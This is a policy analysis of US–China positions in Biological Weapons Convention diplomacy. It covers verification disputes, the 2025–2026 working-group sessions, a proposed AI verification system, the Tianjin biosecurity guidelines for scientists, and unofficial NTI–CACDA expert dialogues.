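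At the annual meeting in December 2025, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part, as it had in the two previous years. Without agreement on those terms, the members could not adopt rules of procedure, which they needed before they could discuss anything of substance. The chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to take 20 minutes but lasted 90. The members then settled the dates of future meetings and closed the annual meeting the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. Many delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing. Over the following days, delegates used the room for informal talks and agreed on some changes to a separate draft on strengthening the treaty.

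Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the treaty's current negotiations, has tried to soften the rule. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told delegates that month, and he began dropping any amendment that only one delegation supported. This speeds up the drafting, but the whole document will still need everyone's consent at the end.

### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

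Governments have tried once to give the treaty an inspection system. A group of government experts reported in 1993 on 21 possible measures, only some of which required site visits. Negotiators then spent years drafting a legally binding protocol. In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that Washington could not support the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the negotiators worked by consensus and had to stop.

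The protocol was still some way from finished when the American refusal ended the negotiation, and it might have failed anyway. Meyer, a Brazilian delegate at the time, recalls wide disagreement on many fundamental issues in the text.

In Chinese officials' simpler account, the United States alone has blocked verification for more than two decades. American officials now emphasise how much has changed. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), a flyer for a US event in Geneva, claims that both weapons programmes and the technologies for combating them have changed from previous decades. On that view, the old draft is out of date regardless of who was to blame for its failure.

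Some of the American objections still have force. Inspectors of nuclear or chemical plants can compare how much material goes in with how much comes out, but this doesn't work for living organisms, which multiply and die. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible. Others would accept an imperfect system that made cheating harder and more expensive. The disagreement is partly about how much certainty is worth the expense, which biologists can't decide for governments.

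### The working group and its seven subjects

The Ninth Review Conference ended a 21-year deadlock in December 2022, when it set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. In a statement carried by EIN Presswire, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government called the result a step forward but regretted that some American proposals were missing.

The group received seven subjects:

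- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for the victims of an attack
- the treaty's organisation and finances

The conference also asked it to design two permanent bodies, one to advise members on science and one to organise technical assistance. Delegations have tied the two together politically, so neither is likely to win approval without the other. Rich countries tend to want the scientific advice, while developing countries tend to want the assistance.

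The group had 60 working days over four years and was encouraged to finish by the end of 2025. It nearly succeeded early, in December 2024, when many members wanted to call a special conference to approve both bodies. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the session, based on an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share.

By the seventh session, in December 2025, delegates were working through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. After a week they had reached the top of page 21 and agreed on about half of the text. At the eighth session, in February 2026, they raised the share to about 75 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

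The ninth session ran from 17 to 21 August 2026. In the formal meeting, delegations at first refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent everyone home early on the first day to "think about if they want to be serious". Progress was quicker once he split the disputes among small private groups. By the end, the support unit counted 93.5 per cent of the text as agreed, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

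This figure may overstate how close the group is to success. Delegates agree to each paragraph provisionally, and none of it binds them unless they later accept the whole document. Meyer had also warned in February that the remaining passages might be the most difficult. They include those on the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting, two subjects he kept off the August agenda because opinions were so far apart.

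The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notice *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and is supposed to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that many members would be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks. A few delegates have privately suggested moving some of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Some specialists favour smaller coalitions of willing states.

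Even a complete success in December would be modest. The review conference would still have to approve the package, and could reopen it. On verification, the draft only creates another working group, which would meet for 20 days a year to study possible measures. Real negotiations might not start until after the 2032 review conference.

### Where the American and Chinese positions differ

**Verification.** China said in a policy paper of 27 November 2025 that it supports negotiating "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". The United States accepts the planned working group on verification but has tried to narrow its task. In February 2026 it proposed that the group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected, and some want verification to cover Article X as well, which would subject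 a refusal to share technology to the same scrutiny as a hidden weapon. In August a compromise based on the wording of Article I settled most of this dispute, but the American delegation also raised questions about the phrase "legally binding".

If inspections are voluntary, a state can turn inspectors away, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. A binding protocol would require states to admit inspectors, but it would also give foreign inspectors rights inside American drug companies and defence laboratories. Several delegations suggest a binding core with voluntary additions.

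China's support for a protocol has so far carried little risk. As long as Washington resists one, Beijing does not have to show whether it would open its own military laboratories. Its support may be sincere, but nobody has been able to test it.

Countries that import biotechnology want a way to challenge refusals to sell it to them, and many regard sanctions as a breach of Article X, which covers transfers for peaceful use. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves what to sell, because a fermenter sold for making vaccines can also grow agents for weapons. China has sided with the importers. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on trade for peaceful purposes, and the United States voted against it. Since then the United States has closed biomedical databases to Chinese institutions and restricted purchases from Chinese biotechnology companies.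 These measures give China more grounds for complaint, although its own controls on genetic material weaken its case.

The dispute over transfer controls is decades old, and the ninth session narrowed it without resolving it. Delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions after drafters rebuilt it from language approved at earlier review conferences, but they left one part open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) gives transfer controls as its main example of an issue that remained deeply contested.

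The United States was more isolated on who may pay for technical assistance. It opposed letting the proposed fund take money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on this wanted more donors, and the Netherlands said it would probably not contribute itself if the EU couldn't. The Americans did not explain their objection clearly, and CBW Events took it as a sign that US policy had changed.

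The two governments disagree less about scientific advice, and the talks on it have gone further. Under the draft, experts from all member states could join a large review group. A committee of up to 25 specialists, serving as individuals rather than government representatives, would write the reports. Temporary groups could study urgent topics at 60 days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. In August, delegates agreed that member states would receive a report every year and a compilation for each review conference.

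A scientific committee would be a real improvement on a brief look at new science every five years. But some delegations want its reports to require consensus, which would let governments suppress findings they dislike. The committee can be useful without unanimity, by setting out where experts differ.

China spoke on science in August 2025 for a group that also included Brazil and Pakistan, and it has not been prominent in the disputes over the committee's design. The United States has objected mainly to wording about the committee's membership, which many delegations want to reflect a fair balance of regions and of men and women. It tried to delete this wording in February, and in August it was the only delegation that refused a compromise. The sharpest disagreement between the two countries in this area is over the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China promotes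 and the United States has stopped supporting.

Outside the negotiations, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has held discussions on what such a body could do. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes dialogues on subjects from scientific advice to practical tools. A later UNIDIR article, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), argues that new measures must also cover threats from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel. These dialogues can give diplomats preparation they need, because officials change posts every few years. By February 2026, only a handful of the people in the room had taken the training on science advice that preceded the 2022 conference.

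### Who has been the obstacle

Guthrie's reports make it possible to count the occasions since 2001 when one state's objections stopped or seriously weakened a BWC process.

| Year | What happened | State objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Negotiations on an inspection protocol ended | United States |
| 2016 | Eighth Review Conference weakened its outcome | Iran |
| 2022 | Ninth Review Conference weakened its outcome | Iran |
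| 2023 | Annual meeting held no substantive discussion | Russia |
| 2024 | Annual meeting held no substantive discussion | Russia |
| 2024 | Plan for a special conference collapsed | Russia |
| 2025 | Annual meeting held no substantive discussion | Russia |

Russia accounts for four of the seven cases, Iran for two, the United States for one and China for none. The American case did the most damage because it ended the only serious attempt at an inspection system. Russia's objections have mostly been procedural and Iran's substantive. In August 2026, a week before the ninth session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and specifically named the BWC.

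The count includes only visible objections, and a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. China's clean record therefore doesn't prove that it would have accepted everything the others stopped. The United States also objected alone more often than before in the smaller disputes of 2026. Still, rivalry between Washington and Beijing has not been the main cause of the treaty's recent paralysis, since Russia or Iran could prevent a decision even if the two agreed on every point.

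### Accusations about weapons work

The State Department's annual compliance reports raise concerns about China's current research as well as the unverified end of its old weapons programme. The Washington Times reported that Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms control, told a conference of the chemical weapons inspectorate that Washington had "compliance concerns" about Chinese work on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins with potential dual-use applications. Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, such as strong sedatives, that an army could use to incapacitate people. In 2021 the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

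Neither concern is a finding that China has biological weapons. The same reports state plainly that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, so the more cautious language about China probably reflects weaker evidence. Beijing rejects the suspicions and says it complies fully with the treaty.

China's accusations focus on American laboratories abroad. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. He called on the United States to give a full account of them and to stop blocking verification. The US government answered that it did not own or run any biological laboratories in Ukraine, and that China was repeating Russian disinformation. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

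Russia took its version of the charge through the treaty's procedures, calling a formal consultative meeting under Article V in September 2022. Delegations from 89 countries attended. American and Ukrainian experts presented a detailed defence of their work, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), which reproduces the US government's account. The meeting reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

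This was the closest the BWC has come in recent years to being tested in a crisis. The members met and exchanged a lot of information, but no neutral body existed to examine it, and nobody could issue a verdict without Russia's consent. Most governments did not support the accusation, yet Russia has kept pursuing it. Russia now wants the yearly declarations to cover military biological work that a state carries out in other countries, a proposal aimed mainly at the United States. More openness of this kind could be useful, but because the proposal comes from Russia, it looks to Washington like another part of the campaign.

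### President Trump's AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Washington Times (2025), he blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and said that many countries were continuing extremely risky research into biological weapons and man-made pathogens. After opposing verification for more than two decades, the United States seemed ready to accept some form of it. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025), a commentary on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, saw little substance in the proposal, as its title suggests.

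Very little detail has followed. Fluegel found no further action by early December 2025. On 15 December the United States held a 90-minute event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, gave the main speech. His presence showed that senior officials took the idea seriously. But the flyer listed only a discussion of what AI is, how it could help against biological weapons and what this would mean for the treaty. It included no description of a system, who would run it or what data it would use. The detailed accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions by CBW Events include no American design either.

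AI could plausibly help check compliance by searching scientific papers, purchasing records and the yearly declarations for inconsistencies, such as a vaccine plant that buys far more growth medium than its output requires. It could also help small countries prepare their declarations. But an inconsistency is only a reason to ask questions. Somebody would still have to visit the plant or get an honest answer from the government, and the treaty provides no right to either. A state could also keep its most sensitive work out of any data the system can read.

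Trust is a further problem. CBW Events asks whether a shared system could learn from classified information without leaking it, and whether governments would believe a result if nobody could explain how the software reached it. China would have particular reason to doubt an American system. An accusation based on a rival's software and data the rival had chosen might deepen suspicion.

Fluegel thinks diplomats should worry less about these flaws and treat the speech as a political opening. He suggests that other members could keep the US interested by offering American AI a role in assistance projects and declarations, even if verification remains unattainable. This is a reasonable way to use a vague promise, but it depends on sustained US attention, and American conduct in 2026 gives limited reason to expect that. At the two sessions since the Geneva event, US delegates tried to narrow the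 scope of verification and questioned whether it should be binding.

Russia called the proposal "brilliant". China does not appear to have responded to it directly. In a policy paper published in November 2025, two months after the speech, China repeated the demand for a negotiated protocol. An AI tool could be part of such a protocol, but China has given no sign that it would accept one in place of the protocol.

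## The Tianjin guidelines for scientists

The BWC binds governments, whereas a code of conduct sets out principles that a profession or institution expects its members to follow, usually without any legal penalty. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, finished in July 2021, are a code of conduct for biologists. A Chinese university, an American university and a network of science academies wrote them, with support from both countries' foreign ministries. The guidelines are one of the few biosecurity texts on which Chinese and American institutions have agreed, but there is very little evidence that they have changed laboratory practice.

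### From a Chinese proposal to a joint text

In 2006 the BWC's members agreed that codes of conduct help raise awareness, and encouraged governments to support them. China made its first proposal on the subject in 2008, according to a UNODA timeline (2021). China proposed a model code in 2015, and Pakistan joined as co-sponsor. Scholars at Tianjin University then wrote a full draft, which the two governments submitted to the 2016 review conference as their *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016). The governments wanted the conference to decide on a code or let later meetings approve one.

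In June 2018, about 100 diplomats and experts discussed the idea at a workshop in Tianjin. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) traces the name to this meeting. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the BWC's annual meeting that year, suggested naming the proposal after the host city. China and Pakistan submitted a follow-up paper in August.

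*Building up the defense line* (Zhao, 2022), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that the US-based Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership approached Tianjin University in late 2020. They offered to turn the Chinese–Pakistani draft into guidelines and to promote the result jointly at the United Nations. The InterAcademy Partnership links more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering, including the US National Academy of Sciences.

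The three institutions began drafting in January 2021 and held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May, where about 20 experts reviewed the text. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry throughout. A State Department office also supported the American side of the project, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. Accounts differ on how many countries took part, from 15 at the workshops to more than 20 in the wider consultation. The academies endorsed the final text on 7 July.

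### The ten principles in a laboratory

Suppose a university team wants to improve gene therapy. Doctors often deliver this treatment inside a harmless virus, but some patients' antibodies destroy the virus before it works. The team plans to alter the virus's outer shell so that antibodies no longer recognise it. The purpose is medical, but a hostile group might try similar methods on a dangerous virus. The full text of the principles appears in China, Pakistan and Brazil's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), and this is roughly what the team would do if it followed them:

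1. Ethical standards: the researchers work only for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use, including harm to the environment.
2. Laws and norms: they learn which national rules and treaties apply, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve the rules.
3. Responsible conduct: they do honest research, recognise that their method could be useful for a weapon, and protect their data, samples and equipment.
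4. Research participants: they look after the mice in the early tests and the patients in the later trials.
5. Research process: they consider the risks at every stage. If an altered shell evades antibodies far better than anyone expected, they reassess the project.
6. Education: students and technicians receive regular ethics training, with advice from social scientists as well as biologists.
7. Publication: the team and the journal weigh benefit against harm. They might publish the medical results and leave out a detail that would mainly help someone misuse the method.
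8. Public engagement: the researchers explain the work and its risks to worried residents.
9. Institutions: the university and the funder monitor the project and make sure that nobody uses the laboratory for harm.
10. International cooperation: the team works with foreign colleagues, shares good safety practice and offers its expertise if a biological threat appears.

The guidelines define "scientists" broadly enough to include funders, teachers and managers, in companies as well as universities. A grant officer who approves a gene therapy project therefore has responsibilities under them.

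A conscientious team would find little to object to in the guidelines, but also little help with a hard decision. The guidelines do not list experiments that need special approval, set a level of risk at which work should stop, or name an office that a worried student could contact, so two universities could follow all ten principles in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same project.

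### What each side gave up

The 2016 draft had nine points and was more demanding in several places.

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2021 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Scientists "shall follow" the code | Voluntary adoption of "elements" of the text |
| Biological weapons | Only in the introduction | In the introduction and two of the ten principles |
| Publication | Restrict or stop the spread of findings that non-state actors might abuse | Balance benefits against harm |
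| Oversight by institutions | Real-time monitoring and an independent risk committee | "Appropriate mechanisms and processes" |
| Human subjects | Informed consent, privacy and legal rights | Welfare and "the highest ethical standards" |
| Training | No separate point | A separate principle, including regular ethics training |
| International sharing | Explore ways to share scientific achievements within the UN | Cooperate and share good biosecurity practice |

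China gave up the stricter wording, the limits on publication and the language about sharing through the UN, which resembled developing countries' demands under Article X of the BWC. It also gave up a reference to a "Community of Shared Future for Mankind", a slogan of President Xi's foreign policy. More surprisingly, the joint text doesn't mention human rights or human dignity, although the Chinese draft instructed scientists to protect human rights and respect human dignity.

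The unofficial English translation of the 2016 draft called on institutions to improve their "censorship mechanism" for publications. The Chinese term is closer to "review procedure", but few American universities would have signed the English version. Deleting that wording probably made the text easier for Americans to accept.

It is harder to tell what the Americans gave up, because they never published a draft of their own. They accepted a Chinese text as the starting point and a Chinese city in the title. The final document also doesn't require any government to disclose anything, even though the US government was concerned about research at Chinese military medical institutions. The drafters have not explained who asked for each change. Some may date from the 2018 paper or have come from experts in other countries.

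The biggest practical loss was the independent risk committee, because an outsider can check whether a university has one much more easily than whether its mechanisms are "appropriate".

### Why the drafting succeeded during the COVID-19 dispute

The guidelines were drafted during a bad year for US–China relations. In April 2021, midway through the drafting, the State Department published its concerns about Chinese toxin research. On 27 August, US intelligence agencies published a summary of their findings on COVID-19. They judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they remained divided over whether it came from an infected animal or a laboratory incident. The following week, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the guidelines in Geneva (Bugos, 2021, *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*).

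The scope of the guidelines probably made agreement easier. They concentrate on intentional misuse and mostly leave aside unintentional harm, though their closing paragraph calls it "equally important". The quarrel over COVID-19 was largely about a possible accident, so the drafters could finish without discussing what had happened in Wuhan. The principles also deal with how scientists should behave in future, so nobody had to admit a past mistake to accept them.

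The choice of authors mattered too. The two foreign ministries supported the work but did not negotiate the wording, so neither had to defend a concession to its rival. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins had cooperated since 2012, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, and the academies gave the project a sponsor that belonged to neither country. The code was also easy to accept because it was voluntary, had no inspections or deadline, and required almost nothing of either government. These explanations fit the facts, but the participants have not published an account of the negotiations that would confirm them.

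### The attempt to win the BWC's endorsement

The academies' endorsement gave the guidelines scientific backing, but China also wanted political backing. China and Pakistan submitted the text to a BWC experts' meeting in August 2021. On 23 September, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent it to the Secretary-General for circulation to the General Assembly. His short covering letter, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021), credits both Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University.

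The US government was more guarded. In a statement to Arms Control Today, which published Bugos's report, the State Department called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" towards encouraging scientific institutions to use the principles. It did not comment on China's move to bring the principles before the BWC. The department may have been comfortable with a code for scientists but wary of a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

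In April 2022 China and Pakistan, now with Brazil as co-sponsor, proposed that the BWC's members endorse the guidelines at the next review conference, encourage their voluntary use, share experience of spreading them, and report the results to the following review conference. The reporting request was useful because it would have given governments a regular occasion to ask whether anyone was using the guidelines.

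In its statement to the conference, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) also urged governments to endorse the guidelines. According to Tianjin University, China's Foreign Ministry sponsored an event in Geneva to promote the guidelines on 29 November 2022, the second day of the conference, and Johns Hopkins and the academies helped to organise it.

The campaign to have the Ninth BWC Review Conference endorse the Tianjin guidelines failed. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), the conference president, Leonardo Bencini, sought consensus by keeping a proposed change if nobody opposed it and returning to previously agreed wording if somebody did. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) lists endorsement of the guidelines among several measures that had broad support but were dropped in the search for consensus.

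Neither account identifies who objected. Iran rejected most of the plans for future work two days before the conference ended, and on the final day Russia refused to accept the review of the treaty's articles. The guidelines may have been dropped along with these larger packages, so their removal is not evidence that the United States blocked them.

China has continued to seek endorsements elsewhere. In November 2025 it hosted a biosecurity workshop in Guangzhou with ten other Asian countries; the United States did not participate. China and Malaysia's *Co-chairs Summary of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) endorses the guidelines as "a practical model". The summary keeps the guidelines under discussion but does not commit any laboratory to a new procedure.

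### Evidence of use

The academies published the guidelines in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members. The World Health Organization's guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences also refers to them. This is good evidence that the guidelines were distributed, but distribution shows only that scientists had a chance to read them.

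The most specific evidence of use comes from Tianjin University itself, which uses the guidelines as a foundation for its teaching. *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers* (Xue, 2023) describes two courses for 1,200 students, one on biosafety and professional ethics and the other on biosecurity law. The students came from subjects including medicine, law and architecture, so some of them will never work in a laboratory. Xue doesn't report whether the courses changed what students knew or did.

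Xue also lists international training, but some of it can't be a result of the guidelines. One workshop for young scientists took place in January 2021, six months before the guidelines were finished. A series on laboratory management in Wuhan, which trained 124 scientists and managers from 48 countries, began in 2018. These programmes may have been valuable, but they would probably have existed without the guidelines.

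No published study appears to show that a university, company or funder reviewed its projects differently because of the guidelines. Xue acknowledges that life scientists still lack awareness of the risks of their research and that empirical evidence is lacking. Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026), by a researcher based in the country, still lists support for ethical and responsible research among the areas that need improvement. The guidelines may have changed some practices anyway, since a university could adopt a principle without saying where it came from. But the people with the strongest reason to publicise a success have cited courses and translations, not changes to laboratory rules.

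### Criticisms of the code

One criticism is that voluntary principles have little effect by themselves. *Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Shang, Mprah and colleagues, 2022) surveyed biosecurity education projects and argued that unless scientists are first taught about the risks, they won't see the need for a code and attitudes will stay "largely unchanged". This criticism concerns how institutions introduce codes, not the ten principles themselves, and the drafters largely agree with it. Wang and colleagues want biosecurity teaching to begin at university and continue throughout a scientist's career.

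The drafters also make a reasonable case for voluntary rules. Wang and colleagues argue that law enforcement is no longer enough as powerful biological techniques spread to more people. Police can't follow every experiment, but a colleague at the next bench may notice that something is wrong, and a code can make that colleague more willing to speak up. A code is much less effective against someone who intends harm, particularly someone working alone or in a secret state programme where everyone shares the same purpose.

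One complaint about the principles is that they are too general. The drafters say this was deliberate, because they wanted a baseline that institutions in very different countries could adapt. They modeled the principles on the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a 2015 code for chemists. In a 2022 article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website, they note that major chemistry associations took up the Hague text and used it in professional training. They attribute part of that success to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which commissioned the text.

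The comparison shows that general principles can spread, but also reveals a weakness in the drafters' plan. The BWC has only a small support unit, so even a formal endorsement in 2022 would have left most of the work to universities and professional societies. Keeping the guidelines general makes sense if those bodies then write detailed rules, but otherwise a university can declare its support without changing what it does.

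The political criticism is that the guidelines serve China's image. Chinese officials have used them this way. Zhao's article presents them as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions". Wang's September 2021 news report, *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, describes the launch as part of China's effort to play a larger role in governing biological risks while it argued with Washington about COVID-19. China could present itself as a leader on responsible science while giving up little, since the text did not require it to open up any of its laboratories.

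The South China Morning Post's commentary argues that the long American involvement should ease suspicions of a diplomatic scheme. Johns Hopkins sought out the partnership and the State Department supported it, so the guidelines were more than Chinese publicity, though they can also serve that purpose. China has a reason to keep promoting them because it wants the credit, but that credit makes them harder for an American government to endorse. American universities could still use the principles under another name, because the drafters invited institutions to take whatever elements they need for their own codes.

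## Unofficial expert dialogues

The Tianjin guidelines came out of a single drafting project, while a Track II dialogue brings the same sort of people together repeatedly and can produce more than a joint text. Organisers hope that private experts who keep meeting will learn to speak frankly, and that officials will hear what they learn. The biosecurity dialogue run by NTI and CACDA held three sessions between April 2024 and November 2025. There is no public evidence so far that it has changed policy in either country, though unofficial talks on military matters seem to have reached senior officials.

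### From invitation to briefing

A dialogue usually has at least one host in each country. American hosts are mostly think tanks, universities and non-profits, while Chinese hosts tend to be closer to the state. CACDA, for example, is an affiliate of China's Foreign Ministry (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). Their paper, *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, reviews the Track 1.5 talks on nuclear strategy, which CACDA also helped to run. Santoro was one of the organisers and Gromoll attended many rounds, so they know the talks well but have a stake in them.

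One dialogue session typically costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded several US–China dialogues. It argues that business-class flights, good hotels and drinks are worth paying for because they make senior people more likely to come and because much of the useful talk happens outside the formal sessions. Governments also pay for some dialogues. A US defence agency funded the nuclear strategy talks almost entirely. The Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation says it supported a security dialogue in Beijing in December 2025 (CUSEF, 2025).

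Organisers look for guests who know the subject and still have contacts in government. In the health care dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Mark McClellan, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, leads the Americans, and Liu Qian, a former vice minister of health, leads the Chinese. According to the committee, other guests at the 2024 session included the head of the Chinese vaccine maker CanSino, an executive from the American drug company Merck, and George Gao, who ran China's disease control centre when COVID-19 emerged.

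The organisers of the nuclear strategy talks opened each round by reminding participants that they were speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote another participant by name. Christopher Twomey, who has taken part since the talks began, calls them "officially unofficial" in an article from the Naval Postgraduate School, where he teaches. Both governments can ignore anything said out of turn.

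These rules keep the discussion from the public but not from the two governments. Organisers told Founders Pledge that each side expects the other to brief its officials afterwards, even when no official attended. One person said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. This is dangerous if a scientist lets slip how to make a pathogen more harmful, so organisers can declare such topics off limits. But participants who want to reassure the other government may want their remarks reported to it.

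Expert dialogues don't have to produce a joint text, and trying for one can make participants more guarded. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, finds that participants are more candid when they don't need a public consensus, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). When there is a text, organisations often endorse it in place of the individuals who discussed it. Fifteen organisations, including Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University centres, endorsed *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came from the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue on military AI. The document states that some participants may not share its views. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) co-hosted the dialogue and its experts helped draft the recommendations, but it did not endorse them because it never endorses such texts.

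Participants then have to get the ideas to officials. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) gives an unusually specific example. After nuclear talks in China in July 2025, the American delegation met staff at the US Embassy in Beijing and later briefed two State Department offices, one for strategic stability and one for China. The health care dialogue sends its text to "relevant high-level departments in both governments", according to the PKU Institute for Global Health and Development's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare* (2024). It is harder to see what happens on the Chinese side. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Global Times that participants in such talks pass proposals to decision-making departments, but he named no department or proposal (*Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026).

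Governments also use the dialogues to test ideas. An official may ask a participant to raise a proposal and see how the other side reacts, which avoids the embarrassment of a formal refusal. American organisers also have a legal reason to keep their government informed, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

### The biosecurity dialogue

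NTI and CACDA held their first session online on 2 April 2024. The experts defined terms, compared practical ways of governing dual-use research, and looked for areas where the two countries could work together. The second session, also online, took place on 14 and 15 January 2025, days before President Trump returned to office. According to NTI (2025), the themes included oversight of dual-use research, DNA synthesis screening, safeguards for AI in the life sciences, and training for young biosecurity specialists. The two hosts met in person in Beijing that November, as planned, after months of trade conflict.

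The joint statement followed in February 2026. In it, NTI and CACDA call on the international community to:

1. make cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors a higher priority
2. take part in joint international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those involving AI
3. invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails on AI tools for biology
4. pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them
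5. support experts who are jointly writing standards for the oversight of dual-use research, which governments could use as a reference
6. develop national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life, which nobody should ever create
7. keep investing in the next generation of specialists through exchanges, workshops and joint training

All four themes that NTI listed for January 2025 reappear here, which suggests that the repeated meetings helped turn discussion into a text. Mirror life was not on that list, so the hosts also took up a new danger within about a year.

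The recommendations on screening and mirror life are the most definite. Screening would be mandatory, so a DNA company could not opt out to save money. But the requirements should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which leaves each government to decide which sequences to check and how to punish violations. The recommendation on mirror life is a flat prohibition, which was probably easier to agree on because no one has yet made a mirror organism. The other five recommendations are so broad that almost any government could claim to be following them. All seven address the "international community" without setting a deadline or making any ministry responsible for acting.

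NTI and CACDA left out the subjects on which their governments accuse each other, including state weapons programmes, the origins of COVID-19 and verification of the BWC. Their statement does not mention the BWC at all. These omissions were sensible for a first text, but they mean the statement cannot ease the suspicions about state laboratories behind the security dilemma.

There is also nothing on what to do in an emergency. Recommending that each country name a contact for biological incidents would have been a modest step and would not have required discussing Wuhan. The larger INHR/CNAS group did recommend a national contact point, but only for AI-related risks.

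Only the two co-chairs signed, Jaime Yassif for NTI and Dai Huaicheng for CACDA. Since CACDA is close to the Foreign Ministry, its signature probably means the ministry had no strong objection to mandatory screening or a ban on mirror life. NTI is independent of the US government, so its signature is much weaker evidence of what Washington would accept. Yassif has since left the position she held when she signed, but NTI says the dialogue will continue.

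### Nuclear security and health care

NTI and CACDA also run a dialogue on nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. Participants have met several times since 2018. Their meeting on 28 and 29 July 2026 was at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments built together. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed on the project in 2011, and the centre opened in 2016. Official cooperation on nuclear security later broke down, but the centre still trains guards and inspectors from across the region.

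In NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* (2026), Simon Thorpe argues that experts can keep talking when officials stop because unrelated disputes can take over any official meeting. In July, for example, the expert participants agreed that small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build in factories and ship to their sites, need extra protection that could cancel much of their cost advantage. Officials from either country might have reached the same conclusion if they had arranged a meeting.

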